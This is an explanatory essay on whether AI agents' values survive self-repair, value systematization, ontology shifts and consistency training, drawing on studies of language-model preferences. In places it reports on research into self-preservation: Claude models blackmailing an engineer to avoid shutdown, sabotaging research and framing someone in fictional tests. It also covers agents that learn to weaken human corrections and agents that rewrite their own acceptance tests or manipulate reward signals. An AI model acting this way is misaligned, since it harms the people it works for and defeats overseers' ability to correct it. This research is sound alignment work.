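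An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn in practice, because the guarantee has to cover even the most awkward data. To prove that some agents will keep expanding without limit, Wang and colleagues assume a utility function that rewards greater flexibility for its own sake. Their result shows a danger for agents that judge rewrites only by immediate gains, but not how often such agents would run into it.

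Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept a rewrite only if it passes two tests. The rewrite must reduce errors on a separate set of data by a large enough margin, and the new rules must belong to a family whose flexibility the designers limited in advance. With high probability, each accepted rewrite then reduces the true error rate by at least some fixed amount. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the best achievable rate is 10 per cent and each rewrite lowers it by at least 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten rewrites. However, the agent may also have a reason to rewrite the tests, and Wang and colleagues say they haven't fully solved how to protect the tests.

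There is a simpler way for the flat-hunter to lose the ability to correct its mistakes. Suppose it repairs its cycle by storing the ranking C, A, B and deleting the reasons for it. If it later learns that the bus from C takes 30 minutes instead of 20, the stored ranking will still put C first. A successor that stored the flat-hunter's goals and their weights could recalculate and choose A. A flat-hunter that suspects its timetable may be wrong should therefore prefer to keep its goals and its ability to learn about bus times. It has no similar reason to let its successor change the weights.

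Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that agents may also have a reason to become harder to correct. If human corrections reduce an agent's utility, it can benefit from modifying itself to weaken their effect. They describe a learner that learns from both task rewards and human corrections but gradually gives the corrections less weight, even as it keeps getting better at its task. The argument is mostly theoretical, though they report a small synthetic study in which visible competence hardly changed as corrections became less effective. A developer who tested only how well the agent did its job could therefore miss the change until they tried to correct it.

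## Do values keep their content when a learner generalises them?

A learner can make its values consistent without deciding to, unlike an agent that rewrites its own code. A child who has learned separate rules about sharing toys, taking turns and not pushing in may come to see them all as matters of fairness, and then ask what is fair instead of which rule applies. This may resolve a conflict between two of the rules without the child intending it.

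The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes this process in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler, broader values. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for a very capable AI to acquire far-reaching goals that its developers didn't want, though he admits the idea is speculative.

### Theories that absorb earlier ones

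Ngo uses the history of science as a model. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as traits that helped animals pass on their genes. In each case, a more general idea covered what people already knew and answered questions the older ideas had left open. Ngo compares this to "grokking", in which a neural network gets much better at new examples long after it has stopped improving on its training examples. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions, which generalise well.

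Ngo's clearest example of systematizing values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Milder cases include someone who extends their concern for the people around them to a much wider circle, and a child who loves winning games and grows up to want large-scale achievements. But Ngo warns against relying too much on moral examples. People rarely feel the need to systematize their taste in food, and AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do.

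A scientific theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. For values, Ngo replaces fit with what he calls conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals the agent already has. But conservatism works differently from fit with data. Newton's and Einstein's theories predicted different orbits for Mercury, and astronomers could compare both predictions with their measurements. When a broad value conflicts with a narrow one, the main evidence against the broad value is the narrow one, which the agent has just started to regard as a mere special case. A learner that strongly favours simplicity can therefore discard the narrow value and lose that evidence.

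### A lie that both old values forbade

Suppose an agent that advises hospital patients has two values. It doesn't lie, and it helps the person it is talking to. Honest and helpful advice nearly always makes people better off, so the agent could come to treat both values as special cases of maximising total welfare.

| What the patient asks | "Do not lie" | "Help this person" | "Maximise total welfare" |
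|---|---|---|---|
| What dose should I take? | Tell the truth | Tell the truth | Tell the truth |
| Did my husband suffer before he died? (He did.) | Tell the truth | Lie | Lie |
| Would this drug trial be good for me? (It would harm her slightly and help thousands of others.) | Tell the truth | Tell the truth | Lie |

Questions about doses give the agent no reason to prefer one value to another. The question about the husband does, because the old values conflict there and the broader one resolves the conflict, assuming the truth would only cause pain. But the broader value also affects the question about the drug trial, on which the old values agreed. If the patient wouldn't join unless she believed the trial was good for her, the agent will now lie to her and harm her.

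Ngo gives a shorter example: someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides honesty is only a means to an end, and starts lying whenever it is useful. This is a change of values rather than a clarification, because the person no longer values honesty for its own sake. Such a change can also be hard to notice. The hospital agent would still give honest answers about doses, and years might pass before anyone asked about a trial.

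The agent could have resolved its conflict with a much smaller change, by allowing itself to lie only to spare someone pointless grief. It would still have told the truth about the trial. A commenter on Ngo's post suggests that people often learn this way, as chess experts do when their rules become more detailed and full of exceptions. But each new kind of conflict may need another exception, whereas a broad value can settle cases nobody has considered yet.

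Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. For example, an AI that has learned to value resources in general might then be trained with money as the only resource. If valuing only money is simpler and earns the same reward, the AI may stop caring about other resources. The two processes can work together. Once most of an agent's values have merged into one, any value left over makes the whole set much more complicated, so a learner that favours simplicity may drop it.

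This could happen to the flat-hunter. Suppose it comes to see low rent and a short journey as two ways of getting more free time, since a lower rent means less overtime. If it then stops caring about room for guests, which doesn't give it more free time, the cycle disappears, because it preferred B to C only for the larger floor area. Its preferences are now consistent, but it has lost a goal that it never decided to give up.

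### Why would a conflict call for a system?

Ngo argues that until an agent systematizes its values, it has no procedure for handling conflicts between its rules. He thinks highly capable minds will tend to find and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. In the discussion of Ngo's post, Wei Dai asks why lacking such a procedure is a problem, since people often just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time.

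That habit can lose an agent money, as the landlord's series of offers to the flat-hunter showed. But an agent can avoid such losses by ranking its options consistently, which doesn't require one broad value. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason to resolve conflicts, but not specifically by systematizing.

Dai suggests several other reasons why people simplify their morality. They may want to reason explicitly about their values, which requires putting them into words and keeping them simple enough to reason with. Moral philosophers may gain status by proposing simple theories that fit many intuitions. Simple values are also easier to show off to a community. Or people may prefer simple values because simplicity works very well in science, even though it may not work well for values.

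Dai doesn't claim to know how far these explanations apply to AI. An AI has no obvious need to impress philosophers, but it might have to put its values into words. Ngo imagines a training method that rewards AIs for accurately describing their intentions before they start a task. Such a method could favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify, even if nobody wanted the AI to have simpler values.

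Thane Ruthenis, who wrote the most detailed criticism of the post, argues that an agent with two conflicting values already has a procedure for choosing between actions. It can be modelled as scoring each action by both values and choosing the one with the highest total. Ngo replies that the total depends on how much weight each value gets, so the conflict remains as a question about weights. The weights matter most where the rules clash, and such cases are rare, so there may be little evidence about them in the agent's past choices. This is a good reply to the claim that the agent's values already determine an answer, but adopting a broader value isn't a way of discovering the missing weights either. The hospital agent's old values never specified how much a patient's trust mattered compared with the health of strangers, so adopting "maximise total welfare" gives the agent a weighting it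 didn't have before.

### Have the old values gone?

Some people who say they have systematized their values may not have done so. One commenter suspects that many self-described hardcore utilitarians have a somewhat confused verbal part that conflicts with their other motives and sometimes suppresses them. Another compares a person's stated principles to a map of their values. Someone who follows the map where it is wrong will probably feel bad, because they have acted against values they still hold.

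Suppose a human adviser converts to utilitarianism, lies to the patient about the trial and feels guilty for weeks. The guilt is some evidence that the adviser still values honesty for its own sake, though people can also feel guilty out of habit about things they no longer think are wrong. If the adviser does still value honesty for its own sake, the repair has failed, because their preferences still conflict even though their stated principles are consistent. They may go back to acting on honesty when they would have to deceive a friend.

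A third commenter would call utilitarianism only an "attempted" systematization, because it sacrifices too many existing values for simplicity. Ngo similarly concedes that utilitarians have to accept many conclusions that seem wrong, and that the theory therefore appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

### Does the broader value replace the old ones or serve them?

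Ruthenis mainly objects that a good reasoner would have no motive to replace its values. If you care about three things for their own sake and discover a simpler principle that generates all three, you still care about the three things. You might use the principle as a shortcut when you are in a hurry, but you would check now and then that it still served its purpose.

According to Ruthenis, this happens whenever an agent thinks about the world at a higher level. Someone who loves Alice and Bob and gets involved in world politics may start working for economic growth, because growth would make both of them better off. Everyone else's prosperity is then only a means to Alice and Bob's. Ruthenis thinks people come to value such goals for their own sake because they forget why they adopted them, and that an ideal agent would never forget.

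Ngo answers that values rarely stay the same as an agent's understanding grows. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, mixed up with their religious beliefs. Darwin's theory showed that this idea was underspecified and changed what people meant by fitness, rather than just adding a higher level of description. Similarly, someone who thinks hard about honesty may find that they never had a definite view about what counts as a lie.

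Ruthenis tests whether values keep their content by imagining a gear in a large machine. He argues that if you want the gear to turn once a minute, learning what the machine is for gives you no reason to want anything else. Ngo replies that you may find you only cared about the gear because it drives the piston, so you wouldn't mind a copy replacing it. He adds that if the gear constantly repairs itself with new material, it may become unclear what counts as the same gear. Ruthenis regards the discovery about the piston as learning what you valued all along. He compares a simpler mistake to having the wrong account number for a friend. After you correct the number, you still want to pay the same person.

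Ruthenis is right that simplicity alone doesn't give an agent a reason to abandon what it cares about. By his standard, the hospital agent could use total welfare as a shortcut for questions about doses, but it should notice that the shortcut fails when someone asks about the trial. But this describes an ideal reasoner. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model will check its shortcuts. Training changes a neural network in small steps. Ngo counts this as a source of conservatism, but he doubts that the size of the change in the network is a good measure of how much its values have changed. The network might keep most of its goals but come to value honesty as a means instead of an end.

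The self-repairing gear is a harder case for Ruthenis. If the agent's idea of "the same gear" doesn't settle the case, the agent can't consult its old value for an answer. He treats such cases as a separate phenomenon, an ontological crisis, in which the agent's model of the world changes and its values no longer clearly apply.

### When the learner's concepts change

The term "ontological crisis" comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a model based on classical physics and tells it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which the model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, it has to translate its goal before it can judge how good a state of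 the room is.

A designer can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

He proposes to carry the old utility function over by matching the states of the new model to those of the old one. A match can be uncertain. If φ(t | s) is the probability with which new state s corresponds to old state t, and U(t) is the value of the old state, then the value of the new state is

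U*(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t),

where the sum runs over all the old states. So a new state that corresponds equally to an old state worth 1 and an old state worth 0 is worth 0.5.

De Blanc chooses the probabilities by looking for translations in both directions that make each model's behaviour match the other's as closely as possible. For example, the agent can translate its position from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the effect of a step to the left, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. De Blanc measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the translations with the smallest total error.

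De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best match his program found, rounded to two decimal places. The last column, which isn't from his paper, shows what the same match would do to an agent that wanted to stand on the second of the four squares.

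| New square | Old square it matches | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to, as most of us would expect. But the agent that wanted the second square now also values the middle square half as much. It would therefore choose to stand in the middle for certain over a 40 per cent chance of reaching the second square. Its old goal did not cover this choice, because the old corridor had no middle square.

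Even the goal of standing at the right end has more than one possible translation. De Blanc mentions a less plausible answer, that the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. This would make good sense if the agent had wanted to be exactly three steps from a noisy machine at the left end. "At the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are different squares in the new corridor, but they were the same square in the old one, so both goals gave the agent the same utility function.

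De Blanc's method favours the right end because the agent can see when it is there and can't move any further right. These facts help match the two models, but they don't show why the agent wanted to stand there. The translation clarifies the agent's goal if it wanted to reach a charging point on the end wall, but replaces the goal if it wanted to be exactly three steps from the machine. We would need the agent's reasons to know which has happened, and the utility function doesn't contain them.

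The search for a match may affect the result as well. Starting from random values, the program reached several solutions that it couldn't improve by small changes, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

### How trained values generalise

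Experiments on language models can show how far a trained value spreads beyond the situations covered in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models made by the AI company Anthropic. In fictional tests, some of its Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted temptation. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then used answers in which the AI also resisted but said more about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The AI resisted in both sets, so the larger drop seems to have come from the reasons it gave.

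The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Even more surprisingly, 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well on the tests as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. Unlike the scenarios, the conversations also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1.

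In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate training runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training that rewarded good behaviour.

These results fit the idea that a model can learn a broad principle and apply it to cases it hasn't seen, but none of them directly shows a model systematizing its values. The researchers wrote the broad principles into the training material, whereas Ngo hypothesises that a model would form a broader value from narrower ones it already had. The researchers also didn't test whether an older value had become only a means to a newer one. A model might also behave better because it has learned to play a more admirable character, and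 Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

Some evidence suggests that the models' values depended on such a character. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The later Claude Opus 4.5 still showed a gap of this kind. This gap resembles the case of the utilitarians whose stated principles may not match their other motives, but it doesn't show that a model is suppressing anything.

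A report from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice conversations, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios close to the tests didn't carry over to their broader audit. But Lindsey's account suggests that current models often have the opposite problem to the one Ngo worries about, with values that apply too narrowly to override much. They could still systematize those values later, for example when they meet situations unlike any in their training.

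To observe this, researchers would have to find out what role a value plays in a model's decisions, because a model that values honesty for its own sake and one that values it as a means will usually give the same answers. They could ask about cases like the drug trial, where the two should differ, but a model might recognise the test or give reasons that aren't its real ones. Lindsey reports growing concern that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Ngo would prefer to measure how well old values have survived by identifying the circuits, or working parts of the network, that produced a given answer. If the circuits behind honest answers used to respond to the prospect of lying and now respond only to how lying affects welfare, the model's values have changed, even if it hasn't yet lied.

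## How consistent are the preferences of current language models?

Making an agent's preferences consistent can clarify its values only if those values were fairly stable beforehand. It isn't obvious that language models have stable values. They learn from the writing of people who disagree, and they may reproduce the disagreements without taking a side. Researchers have tested how stable models' values are by asking models to choose between outcomes, often thousands of times, and checking whether the choices are consistent.

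### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of about 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

The researchers then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. It treats the agent's liking for each outcome as fluctuating in a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

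P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the parrot's average is 1 higher than a coffee mug's, and both variances are 0.5, the agent should pick the parrot 84 per cent of the time. Its occasional choice of the mug counts as fluctuation.

Even with this allowance, some sets of choices don't fit. If the flat-hunter always chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no fitted utilities could make all three choices more likely than not, because the formula always gives the flat with the higher average utility the greater chance of being chosen. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the fitted utilities on choices they had left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of these for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 per cent for answers generated at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad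 test of knowledge (correlation 0.756). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. The paper concludes that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

But this format can't reveal a gap, because a model with no preference still has to answer A or B. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly for their preferences, they gave one of these two answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Some of the preferences in forced-choice data may therefore be gaps or ties.

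*Utility Engineering* found that models valued lives in some countries more than in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a similar hierarchy with a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour some lives, but more even scores with a five-point scale that had a neutral option. A developer who tries to repair the forced choices might therefore be repairing preferences that the model would not otherwise express. The hierarchy could still be real, since a model that has learned to call all lives equal might favour some when forced to choose.

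### Seven-step ladders

Fitted utilities show how consistent a model's choices are across a fixed list of outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the choices stay consistent when one of the outcomes improves. For example, an agent that prefers a pay rise to a holiday should also prefer a larger pay rise to the same holiday.

Claude Opus 4.6 was given outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each by varying a single feature. This produced seven-step ladders with the original outcome in the middle. Human reviewers picked out ladders that needed revising, and GPT-5.5 then had to recover the intended order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed all the checks.

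The models then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 outcomes from outside it, 20 times each. For each ladder and outside outcome, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which are the shares of trials in which the model chose the step on the ladder. A curve passes if it never goes down. Ajayi and colleagues give these examples:

| Result | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
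|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because the model chooses step 5 less often than step 4, although step 5 is better. Each model produced 3,000 curves. The next table shows the percentage of curves that passed for the six models tested both with and without reasoning before answering.

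| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Larger models weren't always more consistent, since the standard GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. That holds within the GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

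The models failed even though they understood the ladders. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0 per cent of the time, yet fewer than half of its curves passed.

A utility function can predict more than 90 per cent of a model's choices even though so many ladders fail. To predict a choice, it only has to identify which of two outcomes the model usually picks, which is easy when they are far apart in value. A curve, however, fails if it goes down at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 92 per cent chance of not going down, only 0.92⁶, or 61 per cent, of curves would pass. The average pass rate in the experiment was 59.5 per cent.

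Ajayi and colleagues found the same combination in their data. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rose or only fell accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in win rates. For a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, the figure was 96 per cent, though only 10.1 per cent of its curves passed. Most curves therefore had a clear overall trend with small reversals.

Some failures don't violate transitivity. If a model's win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, for example, it still prefers both steps to the outside outcome. A completely flat curve passes, which is reasonable if the outside outcome is far better or worse than anything on the ladder, but such a pass is weak evidence of consistency. Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves, so its high score is weaker evidence than it appears. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but reduced the share of curves with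 a statistically reliable trend, so some of the improvement may also have come from flatter curves.

### Asking in another way

Another test of consistency is to ask different questions about the same options. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked what that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. The models were judging someone else's preferences, not their own, but each model's judgments should still have been consistent with one another.

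Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to €1,000 a month for flat A and €1,080 for flat B. The rents are €900 and €1,000, so A is worth €100 more than its rent and B is worth €80 more than its rent. B's rent would have to fall by €20 to make the two equally attractive. But if the researchers ask the model directly for this change, its answer may be that B's rent could rise by €30. A is then the recommended flat under the first method and B under the second.

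Ford and colleagues found the dollar values that best fitted all the answers, without assuming which features mattered. The typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and flats, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotel rooms. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking gave reliably different results in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite options in 2 to 13 per cent.

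In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers turned reasoning off, read the probability of each answer directly from the model, and applied three tests.

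| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Loose ranking | The likelier answer to every pair agrees with one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| Firm ranking | Every answer that agrees with the ranking has a probability of at least 90 per cent | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random for each answer | 13 of 60 |

The first result shows more consistency than it might seem to, because if a coin toss decided each of the 21 preferences, only about one set in 416 would form a ranking. But in 26 of 30 cases, swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking or the way the choices violated it. Some of the consistency may come from the order in which the wrongs were presented. If the principles always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always chose the first wrong would produce a perfect ranking, and it would produce the opposite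 ranking when the researchers swapped the order.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages produced a ranking for four of the five models, and the four rankings were nearly identical. Physical harm ranked as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Yet these average rankings matched none of the individual sets. The researchers warn that averaging over wordings or orders before testing for consistency can create structure in this way. *Utility Engineering* averages over the two orders, so its good fit could hide some similar instability.

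The values a model expresses also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the values of five small models from their short answers to everyday dilemmas, and again from the order of the arguments in longer answers. The two sets were weakly correlated, and alignment training made them only modestly more consistent.

### Noise around a stable core

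The most favourable reading of these results is that models have stable preferences but sometimes make random mistakes. A repair could then clarify a model's values by removing the mistakes. The accuracy of the fitted utilities and the models' near-perfect performance on direct comparisons within a ladder both support this reading.

Random mistakes should cancel out over many answers, but Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers to each question and still found disagreements between their two methods that were too large to be due to chance. Wasson and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly, so luck in sampling can't explain why swapping two options changed the ranking.

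Ajayi and colleagues also argue that random mistakes would affect all topics equally, whereas the failures they found were concentrated in certain topics. Among models that reasoned, 89 per cent of curves about life and species passed, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. This argument is weaker, because random mistakes cause more failures when options are close in value, and the experiment had only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

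A model could still have stable preferences that are distorted by systematic biases, such as a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. Averaging over both orders would then be a sensible correction, assuming that order is a distortion and not part of what the model cares about. This assumption is easy to accept for the order of two options, but much harder to accept for the purpose of the conversation.

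### Different values in different contexts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied that purpose by having five models make the same choices with no context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries, for example on which had the more interesting culture. In the other, they chose between 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*.

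Changing the context had a much larger effect than rewording the question. The models ranked broad categories of outcome in roughly the same order across contexts, but their rankings within categories shifted. Their exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region they treated as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change a rate of two lives for one to about five for one, or to less than one for one.

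The shifts also had a pattern. All five models ranked poorer countries of the Global South higher than usual in the video script and lower than usual with no context. Random mistakes wouldn't push five models in the same direction. This is the best evidence for a second reading, in which a model has several partial value systems and the context determines which one it uses. If so, the answers a model gives without context express just one of these systems, and not necessarily its real one.

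Wasson and colleagues' third test counts against one version of this idea, in which the model draws a complete ranking at random for each answer. If 90 per cent of the rankings put x above y and 90 per cent put y above z, at least 80 per cent must put x above z. Most of the models' choices broke rules like this one. But the test doesn't count against the possibility that a model's values depend on what the question is about.

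Some evidence also comes from models' internal activity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. By strengthening this pattern for one task and weakening it for the other, they could move the probability of choosing the first task from about 1 to 99 per cent.

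Gilg and colleagues then told the model to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to conflict with those of the usual assistant. The pattern found in the assistant still predicted the evil character's choices to some extent, with a correlation of 0.243, and its scores were now higher for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. The characters therefore seem to share part of the machinery for evaluating options but use it to favour different things. The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters.

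### Are there values behind the answers?

A third reading is that a model's choices between outcomes are just answers to questions, with no values behind them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese texts. In the prompt, they told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a certain country. Other models judged pairs of texts without being shown which outcomes had been at stake.

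| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first text won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The models could write better or worse essays, and the judges could tell the difference, but the preferred outcomes had no detectable effect on quality. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. Essays written with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives were no better than those written for a competition with nothing at stake.

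This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as incentives in these tasks, but weaker evidence that the models have no values. A translator may care which charity receives a prize and still translate equally well for either, and developers train models to do good work whatever the reward. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, so the stakes sometimes mattered. Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the most capable models, and they note that in an earlier study, models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

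Gilg and colleagues found that changing an internal evaluation in a model changed what it chose to do, which is evidence that something inside the model underlies its answers. But their experiment involved choices between tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman's involved preferences about states of the world. A model may have real preferences about what to write next and only superficial ones about distant countries.

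The second reading therefore fits the evidence best, with some qualifications. The broad order of preferences that holds across contexts may be a stable core, and restoring it after a slip could be a clarification. The finer rankings and exchange rates depend too much on context for a repair to them to be a clarification. Suppose a developer wants a model to use the same exchange rate between lives in two countries in a news article and in a video script. If the model now uses a different rate in each, its answers don't show which rate to keep, and keeping either one will overrule a preference the model expresses in the other context.

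## Does training for consistency leave a model's values unchanged?

Consistency training is a cheap way to make a model's answers consistent across samples, wordings or formats. It uses the model's own answers instead of human-written labels. If a model values lives at one rate in a news article and at another in a video script, the developer can use this training to reconcile the rates without choosing between them by hand. But where the model's answers conflict, the training has to favour some over others, even though it can look neutral because nobody specifies what the model should value.

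### How consistency training works

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general aim as making this quantity as small as possible:

E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))].

Here x is a prompt, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of varying it or of sampling an answer. The function f picks out what should stay the same, such as the wording of the answer or the activity inside the model. The function d measures how far apart the two results are, and E is the average over prompts and variations. The formula does not depend on whether the answers are good, so a model that always flatters the user does as well on it as one that never does.

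A majority vote is the simplest example. Suppose a model gives a flattering answer with probability p. It answers each question three times, and the developer trains it to give whichever kind of answer wins. Flattery wins with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 60 per cent, this comes to 64.8 per cent, and if p is 30 per cent, it comes to 21.6 per cent. If the training reproduces the votes exactly, a second round moves these figures to about 72 and 12 per cent, and further rounds take them towards 100 and 0. This would clarify the model's values if it had one settled preference and sometimes made mistakes, but if it had been balancing two goals, the training would gradually remove one of them.

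Agreement between samples doesn't guarantee transitivity either. Suppose the flat-hunter chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three samples for each pair raises all three figures to 64.8 per cent, and repeating the process makes the cycle almost certain.

Real methods are more elaborate. In one called self-confidence, the model writes three answers to each prompt, and a program keeps the one whose words the model assigned the highest probability on average. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the kept answers.

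Another method, bias-augmented consistency training, uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question, and the wrapped prompt asks the same question with something added that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's opinion. The developer trains the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt as it gave to the clean one, so choosing which prompt is clean determines which answer the model learns to give. That choice is easy when one prompt contains an added misleading hint, but with a news article and a video script, neither is a clean version of the other.

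### When the clean answers are good

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried the second method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. They trained one version of each model against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They trained another against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model fulfil requests it would normally refuse. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as percentages.

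| Training against | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Resisting a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| Sycophancy | Accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| Jailbreaks | Fulfilling harmful requests, first test | 67.8 | 2.9 |
| Jailbreaks | Fulfilling harmful requests, second test | 47.2 | 8.4 |
| Jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests that look harmful, first test | 89.5 | 77.9 |
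| Jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests that look harmful, second test | 98.1 | 73.1 |

Smaller models had more room to improve on sycophancy. Gemma 3 4B, for example, went from resisting 62 per cent of wrong suggestions to 74 per cent.

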